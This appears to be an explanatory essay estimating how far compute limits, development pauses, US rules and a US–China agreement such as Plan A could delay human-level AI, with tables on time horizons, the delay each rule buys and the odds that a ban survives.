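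As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. They estimate that ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 (10^0.454). The relationship was similar in both families, although the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

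They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers do more of the work towards them after the slowdown begins. If returns to computing power diminish, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

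Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts a slowdown for practical reasons, without any regulation. It assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time needed to obtain more. A rule that held companies to a pace they would have kept anyway would cause no delay.

The model's main assumption now looks doubtful. The model treats computing power as the bottleneck in research, so it assumes AI can't speed up its own improvement without more chips. But METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, not to extra computing power. If that continues, halving the growth of computing power would slow progress by less than half.

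Researchers also disagree about how much limits on computing power would slow the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that if most gains come from techniques that help only in large training runs, limits on scale could slow progress substantially. Both could be right, because researchers might discover a technique under a cap but gain little from it until the cap is lifted.

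### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and its successors need to reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or about 3.4 doublings, which takes 13.5 months at four months per doubling. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* defines a working month the same way and projects that AI will reach it by the end of 2027 if the four-month doubling continues. The table gives all results in months and also covers the older doubling time of seven months.

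| Rule | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| A complete pause of two weeks | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Half pace, starting when six months of work are left | 19.5 | 29.7 |
| Half pace from the start | 27.1 | 47.4 |

A two-week pause in AI development delays human-level AI by at most two weeks. A rule that halves the pace of development doubles the remaining time, so it causes a long delay only if it starts early.

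This is only an illustration. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a month-long horizon could finish half of a set of month-long software tasks, which is far short of human-level AI that could do nearly all cognitive work.

The same example shows why even a perfect limit on computing power might not prevent human-level AI. If regulators froze all the computing power used for AI research and training, progress in the model would slow but never stop, because researchers would keep improving algorithms with the machines they had. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms now improve about 3.5-fold a year. After t years of the freeze, algorithms would be (1 + 1.25βt)^(1/β) times as efficient as at the start, where 1.25 is the natural logarithm of 3.5.

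If β is 1, ten years of work would make algorithms about 14 times as efficient, compared with about 276,000 times if they had kept improving 3.5-fold a year. Reaching the one-month horizon would take roughly 140 years if β is 1 and about 20 years if β is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of the ratio λ/β but not of β itself, so their model can't be used to determine which value is closer to the truth. If AI systems can do the research themselves, both time estimates are too high.

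### How much time different rules could buy

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several rules the US government could impose. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development. One rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the group assumes that by-products of the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% would.

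If a company had been using half its computing power for research and training, the rule would cut this to 10% of the total, a fivefold reduction. But if the company's total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would make up the loss in about 21 months (ln 5 / ln 2.5 = 1.76 years). In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would eventually return to its old rate but stay about 21 months behind schedule. A single cut, however deep, causes a fixed delay, which keeps growing only if regulators also hold down the growth rate of computing power.

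Another proposal would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project finds that this would slow progress less than the 70% and 25% minimums at lower capability levels, but more at higher ones. So which rule delays human-level AI more depends on how much of the research AI is doing by then.

The group thinks that American rules alone can delay human-level AI by at most about a year. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because they rely heavily on American models and algorithms. It expects the United States to speed up again rather than fall behind. The delay could be longer if the United States stayed halted, but few presidents would likely accept that.

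An international agreement could delay development by years and potentially decades, according to AI Futures Project. The group's *AI 2040* presents its recommended version, Plan A, in a scenario where a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

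Plan A includes building human-level AI and would delay it by much less than ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of top human geniuses. They would use these systems to work on AI safety and many other problems.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the *AI 2040* authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. At those odds, a ten-year delay would push back the expected arrival of superintelligence by six months to two years. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter prefers heavy restrictions on chip supply and guesses that these could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years, but gives no calculation.

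### What builds up during a halt

Under Plan A, governments limit the use of better algorithms but let companies keep adding computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, self-improvement would therefore be about 25 times faster, and what would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, self-improvement would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress could take less than a day.

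This build-up can also shorten the delay. Suppose human-level AI is five years away when a ten-year halt begins. If nobody adds chips or improves algorithms during the halt, it is still five years away when the halt ends, and the delay is ten years. If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding techniques they aren't allowed to use, developers might finish within months of the halt ending, a delay of little more than five years.

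Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of chips and chip factories first, and letting software advance slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already permitted.

### How long a ban would survive

A ban with no end date can still fail if a major country withdraws, someone cheats successfully, or the technology advances beyond what the rules cover. If the chance of failure is 5% each year, the probability that the ban lasts 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table compares this with three other cases.

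| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of surviving 20 years | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 36% | 8% |
| 1% throughout | 82% | 61% |
| 1% at first, doubling every ten years | 74% | 4% |
| 5% at first, halving every ten years | 46% | 37% |

A ban that will almost certainly fail one day can still cause a long delay. If its chance of failing is a constant 5% a year, it lasts 20 years on average. Prevention is far harder, because a 90% chance of lasting even 50 years requires a yearly chance of failure of about 0.2% or lower.

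Some supporters of a halt would accept a temporary one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a halt that would end once researchers could justify confidence that resuming was safe, which might take decades. If that took 30 years, a halt with a 5% chance of failing each year would have only a 21% chance of lasting long enough.

Past agreements suggest how much the yearly chance can vary. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A ban on human-level AI might resemble either, depending on who wanted it and why.

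Several things could make a ban more likely to fail as it gets older:

- Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more people break the ban. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year, and argues that a halt of more than a few months would need limits on research too.
- Hidden chips have longer to do their work. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government using the rest in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
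- New leaders take office who didn't negotiate the agreement and may not share the fear behind it.
- Other problems that AI might help to solve, such as pandemics, get worse while people wait.

A ban's chance of failing could also fall over time. Inspectors would learn from experience, and other countries would have more reason to trust an agreement that had already lasted ten years. AI Futures Project argues that early limits on AI would set a precedent and teach officials how to run stricter ones. Heninger expects money and researchers to leave for other industries, which would weaken the lobby for ending the ban. A ban might therefore be most likely to fail in its first few years. But if the technology kept improving, the chance of failure would probably rise again later.

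*The Closing Window* classes some failures of a ban as reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspections or a lack of credible punishment. It considers better algorithms and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Deleting the model wouldn't restore the ban, because other countries couldn't check that no copies remained. To last, a ban has to avoid every one of these nearly irreversible failures, but it can still cause a delay if they happen late.

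### What forecasts assume about regulation

AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will arrive if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group admits that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that it adjusted for delays such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had explicitly left them out. All its forecasts now exclude such delays, so someone who expects strict rules should expect later dates than the group gives.

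Its forecasts are also for a particular milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the dates by which the team's forecasters gave this a 50% chance of happening ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

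Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, instead ask when such systems will arrive, allowing for laws, wars and recessions as well as technical progress. Each forecaster gives a single date, which doesn't show how much each factor affected it. In mid-2026, about 1,700 people on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI", a lower bar than human-level AI, to arrive in mid-2028.

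A late median date for human-level AI is not evidence that forecasters expect regulation to work. Two people might both answer 2050, one because they think human-level AI is technically very hard, without considering regulation, and the other because they think it could be ready in 2032 but governments will hold it back for 18 years. To distinguish these views, researchers would also have to ask respondents when human-level AI would arrive if no government restricted it.

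Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues that the automation of remote work is decades away even without new regulation. The argument is based on a forecast that the growth rate of the AI industry's revenue will fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

A forecaster can give an early median date for human-level AI and still think regulation has a large chance of preventing it. Suppose that, without rules, human-level AI is certain to arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2038, with each of those 12 years equally likely. The median is the start of 2033. Now suppose there is a 40% chance of a ban that prevents it forever, and the other 60% is spread evenly over the same years. The total reaches 50% after ten years, so the median moves only to the start of 2037. If a survey reports the median only for cases in which human-level AI does arrive, the median is again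 the start of 2033, and the result omits the 40% chance of a ban.

Forecasts that compare a world with restraint to one without it are more useful, but rare. One Metaculus question asked when AGI would arrive if three AI labs constrained their capabilities before 2026, and when it would arrive if they didn't. The forecasts were May 2030 with restraint and April 2028 without it, a difference of about two years. Only 15 people took part, and the labs didn't meet the condition, so no one can score the 2030 forecast. The gap may also understate the effect of restraint, because labs might be more likely to hold back if AI were advancing alarmingly fast. The question also covers restraint by only three labs, which would probably achieve less than a law that bound all labs.

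In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that, before 2030, the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI. They had given higher odds to a looser treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, at 20% by 2030 and 37% by 2040, according to an October 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, even if it caused no delay. In the 12-year example above, a 5% chance of a ban that prevented human-level AI forever would move the median by only about four months.
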